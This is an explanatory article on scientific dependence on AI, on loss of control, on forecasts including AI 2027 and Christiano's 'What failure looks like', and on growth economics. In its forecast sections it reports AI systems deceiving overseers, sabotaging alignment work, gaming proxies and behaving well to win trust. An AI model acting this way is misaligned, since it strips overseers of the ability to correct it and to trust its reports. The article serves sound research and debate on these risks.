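# Dependence on AI for Science and Engineering: Renaissance or Hidden Loss of Control

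## What it means to depend on AI for science and engineering

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much of the work in some branches of research and design. They write software, propose experiments, prove theorems and help design proteins. As people hand over more of this work, they may gain more discoveries and wealth, but they may also find it harder to check, correct or stop the systems. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether both could happen at once and whether anyone would notice.

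In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), the computer scientist Amit Sahai imagines a decision about whether to build a nuclear fusion plant designed by a future AI system. The plant would produce one terawatt, about as much as a thousand large nuclear reactors, and would sustain and control the fusion reaction by a method no person had thought of. The electricity would be clean, cheap and abundant, and robots could make the parts and assemble the plant right away. But nobody has ever run anything like it, so engineers have no operating experience to draw on when they ask how to contain a failure, where the stored energy goes at shutdown, or whether the materials will behave as expected.

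Somebody has to decide whether to build the design. People could wait until enough of them understand why it works and what justifies confidence in its safety, as Sahai would want, and go without the electricity in the meantime. Or they could let AI systems answer the safety questions too, and eventually let them decide whether to build. Sahai calls this second option a serious position, though it would base enormous decisions on reasons that no human community understands.

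The plant's owners would depend on AI in a way that a chatbot user does not, even if the AI was not hostile, the design was sound, and the plant ran perfectly for a century.

### A day, a year, for good

Using AI, relying on it and depending on it differ in what would happen if the AI were no longer available, although people often speak of them as the same thing.

A researcher *uses* an AI system whenever it does some part of the work. If the researcher could do the same work without it for a day, only a little more slowly, that is use alone. *Reliance* begins when people arrange their work around the system, promising dates that assume it and acting on its output without redoing it. Losing the system for a day then disrupts their work, but if they only rely on it, their output recovers within a year, which is long enough to hire, retrain and bring back old methods. *Dependence* is the degree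 to which a field's output or safety would fall if it lost its AI systems. It is clearest when the loss lasts a year or is permanent, because by then the stopgaps have run out and people have only their own abilities left. The definition includes safety because safety can fall even when output doesn't. For example, a hospital that lost its AI might read as many scans as before but miss more tumours.

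Nearly every scientist uses a spell-checker, but no science depends on one. If spell-checkers were unavailable for a day, a few typing errors would get through, and if they disappeared for good, publishers would hire more proofreaders. Some of the AI use in research is still of this kind. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, cites estimates from September 2024 that AI-assisted writing made up as much as 22% of published work in computer science and about 9% in mathematics. These figures measure use, and researchers who lost this help would write their own sentences again, with mostly the same findings.

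Chip design is harder to classify. A modern processor holds tens of billions of transistors, too many for any team of engineers to lay out by hand, so software does it, and some of that software now uses machine learning. If engineers lost only the machine learning, they would go back to older layout programs and accept a slightly worse chip or a later delivery date. If they lost all automatic layout for a year, work on new leading-edge processors would nearly stop, while factories went on making the old ones. If they lost it for good, somebody would rewrite it from the published algorithms. So chip designers depend heavily on the software over one year but much less over thirty. What people can fall back on matters more here than how much of the work the machine does. Chip designers have relied on layout software for decades without losing control of chips, because they write the specification,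 simulate the layout, test the silicon that comes back, and can throw the design away.

*When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines *recursive self-improvement* as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic adds that this has not happened and is not inevitable. If it had gone on for five generations, losing the system for a day would delay the sixth. Losing it for a year would send human researchers back to the last version they understood, which may be four or five generations old. Losing it permanently would be different, because the fifth generation would already be at work in laboratories and power grids and would remain there after the system that designed it was gone. People would depend on a system that they could run but not repair. They would have the chip designers' fallback, published methods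 and people who know them, only if someone had insisted on it along the way.

Anthropic itself is wary of this step. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that, in its prospectus for a stock-market listing, the company says it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude build its successors without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible.

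### Two futures, one power plant

Deep dependence is compatible with two different futures. In a *renaissance*, AI speeds up science and engineering, people benefit, and they can still direct and correct the systems. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, redirect or stop the AI systems that matter, whether or not any system intended it. The fusion plant could supply power in either future, and the difference would show only when the operators wanted the plant, or the AI behind it, to do something else.

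Control can fail because a system resists correction, which requires a system that can act. Such systems exist, including *agents*, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves and choose their own steps. Jedlička separates agents from specialised tools, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and from assistants, which respond to requests. A research agent breaks a large objective into smaller ones, may pass them to sub-agents, and works through literature, hypotheses, experimental designs and criticism. In automated laboratories, it also directs robots. The scientist's role can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

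An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. Misalignment can come from training on *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as a test score or a count of papers. Developers cannot score a system on "good science", so they score it on something they can measure, and training strengthens whatever raises the score. Suppose the fusion designer was trained on a simulator. The simulator's safety rating is a proxy for a safe plant, and a design that exploits a flaw in the simulator can earn the same rating as a safe plant, or a better one. If the system has come to pursue the rating itself, a human correction that would lower the rating is an obstacle to its goal, and it could resist the correction without any malice.

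Control can also lapse because people stop exercising it, even if the AI never resists. For example, operators might still have an off switch, but the engineers who would have known when to press it have retired, and the reviewers, after approving four hundred good designs, read only the summaries.

People who have stopped using a power have not lost it if they can take it up again, but doing so takes time and skill. If they would need ten years of retraining before they could correct a system that can do serious harm in a week, they have authority over it only in name. The harm done by taking back control also matters, because operators will hesitate to use a switch that blacks out a continent.

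At least one company already routinely hands part of its oversight of AI to machines. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed public measures of how well people oversee AI agents. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Anthropic's own figures. Its after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for a closer look, and about 50 of these go on to human review. That may be a sensible use of reviewers' limited attention, provided the monitoring picks the right 50. This is some way short of a lapse of control, but people review only the transcripts that an automated filter sends them.

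Both kinds of loss can be sudden or gradual. A system might copy itself beyond its developers' reach in an afternoon, or it might gain a little more influence each month over the evidence people use to judge it. A company might drop human review in one decision to meet a deadline, or a profession might give it up over twenty years without ever deciding to. Gradual losses are easier to miss, if only because no single event marks them. Researchers use the term *gradual disempowerment* for the slow version across a whole society, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state.

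### Hidden from whom

A loss of control is *hidden* when the usual signs of success, such as growth and discoveries, do not reveal it. This can happen without anyone concealing anything. Counts of discoveries do not measure whether people can still correct a system, so people who have lost that ability see the same rising count as people who have kept it, until they want a correction.

The same loss may be invisible to some people and fairly plain to others. The public sees cures, prices and wages. Governments and outside experts see somewhat more, depending on what companies show them. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was given unusual access to Anthropic to examine how far AI had sped up the company's AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR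 found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, that the material could speed up other AI developers, is believable, but outside readers still can't see the redacted evidence.

Developers see more than anyone else, but they may see it late. According to Europa Press, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that data on its pace of development arrive with a delay, so the company might recognise a marked acceleration only after it had happened. If a loss of control were hidden from developers too, nobody would be able to raise the alarm.

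### How far dependence has gone by late 2026

Dependence has probably gone furthest in the companies that make AI. Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions at Anthropic in September 2026, according to the prospectus described by Europa Press. In June, the company's figure was over 80% of merged code (Fortune, 2026). Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the code (*Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, EconoTimes, 2026).

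Such shares deserve some suspicion. In January 2026 the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026), yet five months later Anthropic's own figure was lower. The share depends a good deal on which code one counts. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a response to an October 2025 claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put AI's share of merged lines at the time at roughly 50%. The share was closer to 90% only if one counted all code that was of any use, including scripts run only once.

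The share of code Claude writes measures how much Anthropic uses it, not how much the company depends on it. Writing code is also only one part of building a model, and a broader count of the company's research tasks shows a more modest role for Claude. Anthropic graded these tasks on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August 2026, IT之家 reports, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration or higher, and none of it was fully autonomous. Claude also did the grading, which is a reason for caution.

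METR's assessment comes closer to answering the question. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic without its AI, which writes nine-tenths of its code, would drop from 2 times its old pace to about 1.2 times, losing two-fifths of its speed. The estimate is uncertain. The acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models.

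Even two-fifths may be too low, because the calculation assumes that people could pick up the work where the AI left it. Europa Press reports that in the three months to September 2026, the average daily volume of code per Anthropic engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Engineers who lost Claude would still know how to program, but they would be responsible for an enormous amount of code, most of which no person had written.

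In the wider economy, AI use has spread much further than dependence on it. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists, using a Census Bureau survey, put the share of US business establishments using AI at 25.0%, with computing and publishing firms above 60%. The share had stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Counting firms understates how many people work where AI is used, because large firms are more likely to use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when weighted by employment.

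Employees' answers to surveys suggest that their dependence on AI is shallow. In August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. About a fifth of all employees therefore used it less often than a few times a week, and most of them could lose it for a day without noticing. Daily use reached 44% in the technology sector. Among employees whose organisations had adopted AI, 65% said in May that it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* likewise locates the benefits more in individual tasks than in wider workplace systems, and an organisation that has not reorganised its work around a tool can usually stop using it.

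These surveys measure how much people use AI. Only a withdrawal test, in which people work without AI for a planned period, would measure dependence directly. Light users also depend on AI indirectly, through suppliers that depend on it. A firm that could give up its chatbot tomorrow may still run on software written by a handful of AI companies' models.

### An old worry

People worried about depending on machines they didn't understand before there were computers. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in separate rooms while a Machine supplies their air, food and conversation. They revere it, but nobody understands it as a whole any longer, and when it breaks down they die because they have let the knowledge of how to repair it lapse, not because the Machine is hostile. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in "Some Moral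 and Technical Consequences of Automation" (1960) that a machine may act so much faster than people can follow that their criticism comes too late, so they had better be sure it has the purpose they really want. Today's debate over misalignment starts from much the same point, but the machines now do research. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) distinguishes AI as an instrument, which performs a defined task within limits that researchers set, from AI as a participant, which forms hypotheses, designs experiments and proposes what to do next. Jeannot compares the change to the move from craft workshop to factory, and fears an intellectual dependency with no obvious exit, in which people need AI both to produce theories and to explain them. Jeannot still thinks AI-driven science is worth serious investment, but wants laboratories to deal with these problems while they deploy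 the systems instead of discovering them afterwards.

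## The futures that have been forecast

Four forecasts, written between 2019 and 2025, cover most of the range of expert opinion about where dependence on AI leads. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to cure most diseases within a decade or so if things go well. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was then at OpenAI, describes a society that grows richer while it loses influence over its own future. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors present a scenario with two endings, one of which is fatal to humanity. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, while people stay in charge.

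### Amodei: a century of biology in ten years

*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, assumes that "powerful AI" already exists and forecasts the five to ten years after its arrival. Amodei described this AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026, but that it might take much longer.

Amodei argues that biology advances mainly through a very small number of discoveries, often new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Perhaps one is made each year, and together they arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. A powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist" that invents methods and runs experiments as well as analysing data, and many copies could work at once. If it made these discoveries at least ten times as often, the next 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5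 to 10 years. That progress would end most diseases and most mental illness, and possibly double the human lifespan.

The forecast depends on the claim that a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back. Amodei points out that the same few researchers make them repeatedly, often on small projects that nobody expected much from, and that many could have come sooner. For example, scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. These patterns could also have other explanations. A researcher who succeeds once gets a better laboratory and better students, which makes a second success more likely at any level of talent, and a missed discovery is much easier to spot in hindsight.

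Amodei's forecast could still hold if only half of progress sped up. Suppose the big discoveries account for exactly half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace. If the two halves simply add, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast, and ten years bring 55 years' worth, which is within Amodei's range. If the fast half has to wait for the slow half, the gain could be far smaller.

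Amodei concedes that much research involves waiting. Cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of long-term effects in people can take decades. Good data are scarce, and some discoveries depend on others. He is therefore very sceptical of a hundred years' progress in one year, and expects AI's ability to build better AI to matter less than many people suppose. Clinical trials worry him less. They are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need huge studies to detect the benefit, whereas regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which worked well, in nine months. Outside medicine he is more cautious, and sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace.

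Amodei is describing what happens if everything goes right, so he mostly takes human control for granted. Science would still depend very heavily on AI. His virtual biologist would operate laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run, much as a senior scientist instructs graduate students. He doesn't explain how people would judge those instructions.

In January 2026, Amodei described the same country of geniuses as a danger in "The Adolescence of Technology". The essay covers AI systems that act against people, misuse by terrorists, misuse by governments or companies seeking power, mass job losses, and the side effects of very rapid change. Amodei did not withdraw his hopeful forecast, but he now thought people would have to work to reach that future safely, with powerful AI perhaps only a year or two away. He also rejected the argument that highly capable AI will almost inevitably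 seek power, which he said depends on a hidden assumption that such systems obsessively pursue one narrow goal. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, objects that this is the conclusion of a careful argument, not a hidden assumption. Even if Amodei is right, people could still lose control by ceasing to exercise it.

### Christiano: getting what we can measure

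Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) forecasts, without dates or growth figures, that machine learning will make people much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure and only a little better at reaching other goals. This is because machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, and trial and error depends on measurable results. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Trial and error won't show whether Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants, because the answer comes too late and nobody agrees on how to score it.

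They will try to use this power through proxies. A company aims for profit as a stand-in for value to customers, and a police force aims for fewer complaints as a stand-in for safety. This works until the systems find easier ways to improve the number, such as manipulating customers or suppressing complaints. People notice and improve the proxy or ban the trick. But as the economy becomes more complicated, finding and fixing bad proxies becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand that job to AI as well and judge its work by another proxy.

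Christiano does not expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, people do get richer for a while. Many sense that something is off, but their calls for reform are poorly targeted, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Educated people disagree in good faith about whether the world is getting better, since the early stages look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Because the appearance of prosperity is one of the measurable goals the AI systems pursue, it is poor evidence that all is well. Later writers developed this idea under the name of gradual disempowerment.

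Bad proxies are an old problem, and institutions have coped with them before, if imperfectly. Christiano grants that they would do so again for some time. The disagreement is over whether the difficulty of fixing proxies will grow faster than people's tools for fixing them improve, and he measures neither. He is pessimistic because fixing proxies requires the kind of judgement that nobody can score.

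The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Developers search through vast numbers of possible systems and keep those that perform well in training. A system that wants influence and understands that good performance leads to wider use will perform well, so its score will look like that of a system that simply wants to do the job. Christiano doesn't know how often such systems would turn up. Many goals make influence useful and few match what developers intend, which suggests that they would be common. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so it might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it was clever enough to scheme.

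Once AI systems that seek influence exist, people have trouble getting rid of them. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy also rewards those that are good at seeming so. People need automated monitors to watch systems cleverer than they are, and the monitors may come to seek influence too. Occasionally a system fails badly, perhaps an automated company that takes people's money and disappears. Christiano adds that if people deal promptly with every small failure, they may never see the medium-sized one that would have persuaded them to take stronger action.

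In the violent version of the ending, people can no longer manage without the machines when a war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off one automated failure after another. In a bloodless version, military leaders give an order and nothing happens. Christiano compared the systems to 100 billion employees on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. Once the systems do most of the world's work, people would have no other workforce to turn to, and the systems could stop anyone who tried to undo the change.

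Proxies could drift away from what people want even if no AI system ever sought influence, so evidence that AI systems behave well would address only half of the essay's concerns.

### *AI 2027*: one boom, two endings

Christiano gave no dates, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) sets out its scenario month by month. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

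OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of work with AI improves algorithms as much as a week and a half without it. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress and computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

| Date in the story | State of AI research at OpenBrain | Progress multiplier |
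|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI helps with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Each researcher manages a team of AI agents | 3 |
| March 2027 | 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder, Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | AI does most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4, better at AI research than any person | about 50 |

AI 2027 gives a modest figure for March because it treats coding as only one part of research. Agent-3's copies are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but somebody still has to choose good experiments and wait for the computers to run them. In June, removing every human researcher would still halve the pace, but by September the humans can barely follow the work.

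Agent-4 is misaligned because of how OpenBrain trained it. Researchers mainly rewarded success at hard tasks. They could reward honesty only where they could check the answers, and elsewhere they rewarded the appearance of honesty. Agent-4 ends up wanting to advance AI research and treating everything else as an obstacle. It also does the research on keeping AI aligned, and it withholds anything that might expose its own misalignment.

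Researchers find evidence, but not proof, that Agent-4 is deliberately sabotaging alignment work. Copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to them, as if the noise were disrupting the sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also raise alarms, though they have given false alarms before. Somebody leaks a memo to the press. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind.

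In the *AI 2027* race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue with Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and works to make itself indispensable. Senior officials soon feel that losing Agent-5 would be like losing their laptop and their best friend at once. People are very optimistic during the 2027 holiday season, which is probably the last time they could have kept control. In 2029 American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace treaty and hand over to a joint successor, which is also misaligned. Poverty has ended, most diseases have cures, and alignment appears solved because the AI is waiting to act until it can't lose. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

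In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the vote is instead 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the private channel between the copies of Agent-4, brings in outside experts, and questions isolated copies until their answers conflict. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds a system that reasons in plain English, which people can read. The new system multiplies the pace of research by 20, down from 70 with Agent-4. Better-aligned successors follow, and in April 2028 OpenBrain has its first superintelligence.

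The public would have a hard time telling which ending it was living in. AI 2027 describes the 2028 economy in almost the same sentences in both, with spectacular growth, new medicines every week, and people who are happy to lose their jobs because the government's AI manages the transition so well. The treaty and the joint successor also appear in both. An AI that wants what people want would build many of the same factories as one that wants power, which has every reason to produce a boom because being useful wins it trust and the new factories will later be its own.

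The slowdown ending isn't clearly a renaissance, either. AI systems do most of the work on the safety case for the 2028 superintelligence, and the human researchers can't keep up with it. A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials holds control. By 2030 its members probably know whether they hold power permanently, though outsiders may not. *AI 2027* describes this ending as a forecast, not a recommendation. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a later discussion of the group's work, sums up the two outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

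The weakest part of AI 2027 is probably its speed. The scenario itself acknowledges that AI might go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all people up to five times slower or faster than depicted. A slower pace would have given the worried researchers in the story time to finish their tests. AI 2027 also notes that misalignment will be much easier to spot if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English.

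### How the dates have moved

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given its level of detail. Detailed predictions are more likely to be wrong, but Lifland thinks they are still worth making.

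The dates forecast in *AI 2027* have since moved in both directions. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a delay, with AI coding autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence arriving in 2034. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from their research group, the AI Futures Project, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system good enough that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

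A simple model in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update shows how such dates are calculated. It uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving May 2028.

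Nobody knows today's uplift very well, and the forecast date for the automated coder depends heavily on it. The same update mentions an April survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4 and a METR study that found at most 1.2, a figure METR itself thought too low. With the other guesses unchanged, an uplift of 4 puts the automated coder in autumn 2027, and an uplift of 1.2 delays it to spring 2029.

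Then METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the story. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this an even chance before 2029. The forecast has moved a long way because of one uncertain measurement, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, they have moved their dates earlier at least three times in 2026, and the measurement comes from inside an AI company.

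The group doesn't want its forecast to come true. In July 2026 it called for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under this plan, "AI 2040", superintelligence would arrive in 2040, after a decade spent on alignment and on keeping the changes reversible. Only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, but the group thinks people could stay in control despite mass unemployment.

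### Narayanan and Kapoor: a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025, puts the transformation decades away. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations change how they work to use it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a laboratory breakthrough does little to speed up the later ones. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, when they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, because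 somebody has to show that it is safe. They have also warned that AI could increase the number of scientific papers without speeding up scientific progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI partly because it is profitable. Unsupervised AI makes too many costly errors, so a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning what people allow it to affect, and would limit its power with audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, arguing that a system that badly misread its instructions would fail in minor uses long before anyone trusted it with major ones.

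Christiano and *AI 2027* both answer this last point. A system that wanted more power would behave well in minor uses in order to be given major ones. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-5 passes every small test and is given more power each time. A record of good behaviour protects people from clumsy systems, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that knows people use the record to decide how far to trust it.

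In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several members of the *AI 2027* team published a joint article on where the two camps agree. They agreed that AI that can do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that a secret explosion in AI capabilities inside a company would be bad. They still disagree mainly about whether AI that capable is close.

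In 2026, most use of AI in the wider economy is still light, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but METR's estimate for Anthropic fits *AI 2027* better. An AI company can use its own models for its own research without finding customers, getting regulatory approval or rebuilding factories, so most of the obstacles that slow adoption in "AI as Normal Technology" don't apply to it. Slow adoption in hospitals would give little protection against fast change at the AI companies that supply them.

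### What each forecast predicts

Fast growth would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, but it wouldn't help distinguish Amodei's future from the race ending of *AI 2027*. The last column of the table marks the rows where a renaissance and a hidden loss of control would look the same to the public before any final catastrophe.

| | Amodei | Christiano | *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor | Renaissance and hidden loss of control |
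|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Growth** | Very fast, if all goes well | People get richer for a while | Speeds up about thirtyfold in both endings | Gradual, over decades | **Same** |
| **Discoveries** | 50–100 years of biology in 5–10 | No specific forecast; measurable results improve | Cures for many or most diseases by 2029 in both endings | Slowed by testing and adoption | **Same** |
| **Incidents** | No forecast in 2024; serious risks in 2026 | Occasional failures that people patch, then perhaps a cascade | A leaked warning in 2027; in the race ending, calm until 2030 | Ordinary accidents and misuse, which institutions learn from | **Same** until very late |
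| **Human jobs in research** | AI performs or directs nearly all biology | No specific forecast; human reasoning counts for less | People barely follow the work by September 2027 | More specifying and supervising | **Same**: people do less of the research themselves |
| **Ability to stop AI** | Mostly taken for granted | Fades until orders go unheeded | Race: gone after 2027. Slowdown: held by a small committee | Kept, through deliberate limits on AI's power | **Different**, but hard to see until someone tries |

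## How AI research could raise economic growth, and what it has added so far

Both the hopeful and the frightening forecasts assume that AI will speed up research enough to make economies grow much faster. Economists have studied for decades how research turns into growth, and in their standard equation such a boom is possible only under fairly demanding conditions.

### The equation for new ideas

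In the long run, most growth in income per person comes from new ideas, from better transistors to better ways of stocking a shop. The standard equation for how fast they arrive is

dA/dt = δ × S^λ × A^φ

Here *A* is the stock of knowledge, and dA/dt is the knowledge added each year. Economists can't count ideas, so they usually infer *A* from how much an economy produces with a given amount of labour and equipment. *S* is research effort, traditionally the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the general pace.

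The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much discoveries increase when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. Researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, which puts λ below 1. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers make only 68% more discoveries.

The other exponent, φ (phi), describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, as calculus did in physics, and negative if new ideas get harder to find because researchers discover the easy ones first.

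Suppose a thousand researchers add ten units of knowledge a year to a stock of 500, so that knowledge grows by 2% a year. Once the stock reaches 1,000, adding ten units would mean growth of only 1%. If φ is −2, the same researchers would by then add only a quarter as much, 2.5 units, and growth would fall to 0.25%. If λ is 1, keeping growth at 2% would then take eight thousand researchers.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, uses exactly these values. They come from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses somewhat different values, with λ at three quarters and φ at −1.4. With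 these values, each doubling of technology requires about nine times the research effort, so the two papers nearly agree. Jones (2025), a Stanford economist, calls this growing need for research the Red Queen theory, because researchers have to run faster and faster just to keep growth at 2%.

### When AI supplies the research effort

Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015. People can't sustain that growth forever, because the population grows much more slowly than 4% a year and a scientist takes more than twenty years to raise and train. An AI researcher needs only a computer to run on, so if AI can do the work, *S* depends on the number of chips and how much research each chip can do.

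Growth can then fund more research. New ideas make the economy richer, a richer economy buys more chips, and the chips produce more ideas. Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on how much research effort increases each time knowledge doubles. With the values in the example above, effort must rise eightfold to keep growth steady. If a doubling of knowledge only doubles spending on AI research, effort falls far short of that and growth slows. Effort does rise eightfold if the same doubling also lets each dollar buy twice as much computing and each unit of computing do twice as much research. If effort rises by more than that, growth accelerates. Mathematically it could do so without limit, but in practice something such as energy or raw materials would run out.

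MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if effective research effort grew fivefold every year after AI had caught up with human researchers, technology would reach about 50 times its starting level within a decade. The same progress would otherwise take more than 300 years. They also consider an equation in which growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Each fivefold increase in effort would then add the same fixed amount to the growth rate, so the gains would be much smaller. It is hard to tell from past data which equation is right at such levels of effort, because nobody has ever increased research effort anywhere near fivefold in a year.

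Adding more AI researchers can't keep growth accelerating if there are parts of research they can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency improvements, which let the same chips supply more AI labour, from capability improvements, which let AI do new kinds of task. With efficiency improvements alone, the tasks left to people make up a growing share of research costs, until people are the limiting factor and growth slows. Capability improvements alone can't sustain an acceleration either, because the supply of AI labour also has to keep growing.

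### Weak links

A *weak link* is a step that nobody can speed up, so it limits the speed of the whole process. Suppose a research project takes ten months, with nine months of reading, calculating and programming, and one month of laboratory work. If AI cuts the nine months to almost nothing, the laboratory work still takes a month, so the project runs at most ten times faster. If experiments and approvals take three of the ten months, the project runs at most about 3.3 times faster.

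| Share of the time that AI can't shorten | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| Three tenths | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| Half | 1.8 times | 2 times |

In the middle row, replacing an AI that speeds up its tasks tenfold with an infinitely fast one raises the overall speed-up only from 2.7 to 3.3. Keeping the tenfold AI and halving the time for experiments and approvals would raise it to 4.5. Past a certain point, then, a laboratory gains more from faster experiments and approvals than from faster AI.

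This limit matters for Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in ten years. If each line of research has to run ten times faster, the steps AI can't shorten must take up no more than a tenth of the time today, which doesn't seem true of drug development. But a field can also speed up by running more projects at once. A hundred teams that each need three months in a laboratory can finish a hundred projects in the time one team needs for one, if there are enough laboratories and, for medicines, enough patients willing to join trials. Running projects in parallel helps less when each discovery depends on the one before it.

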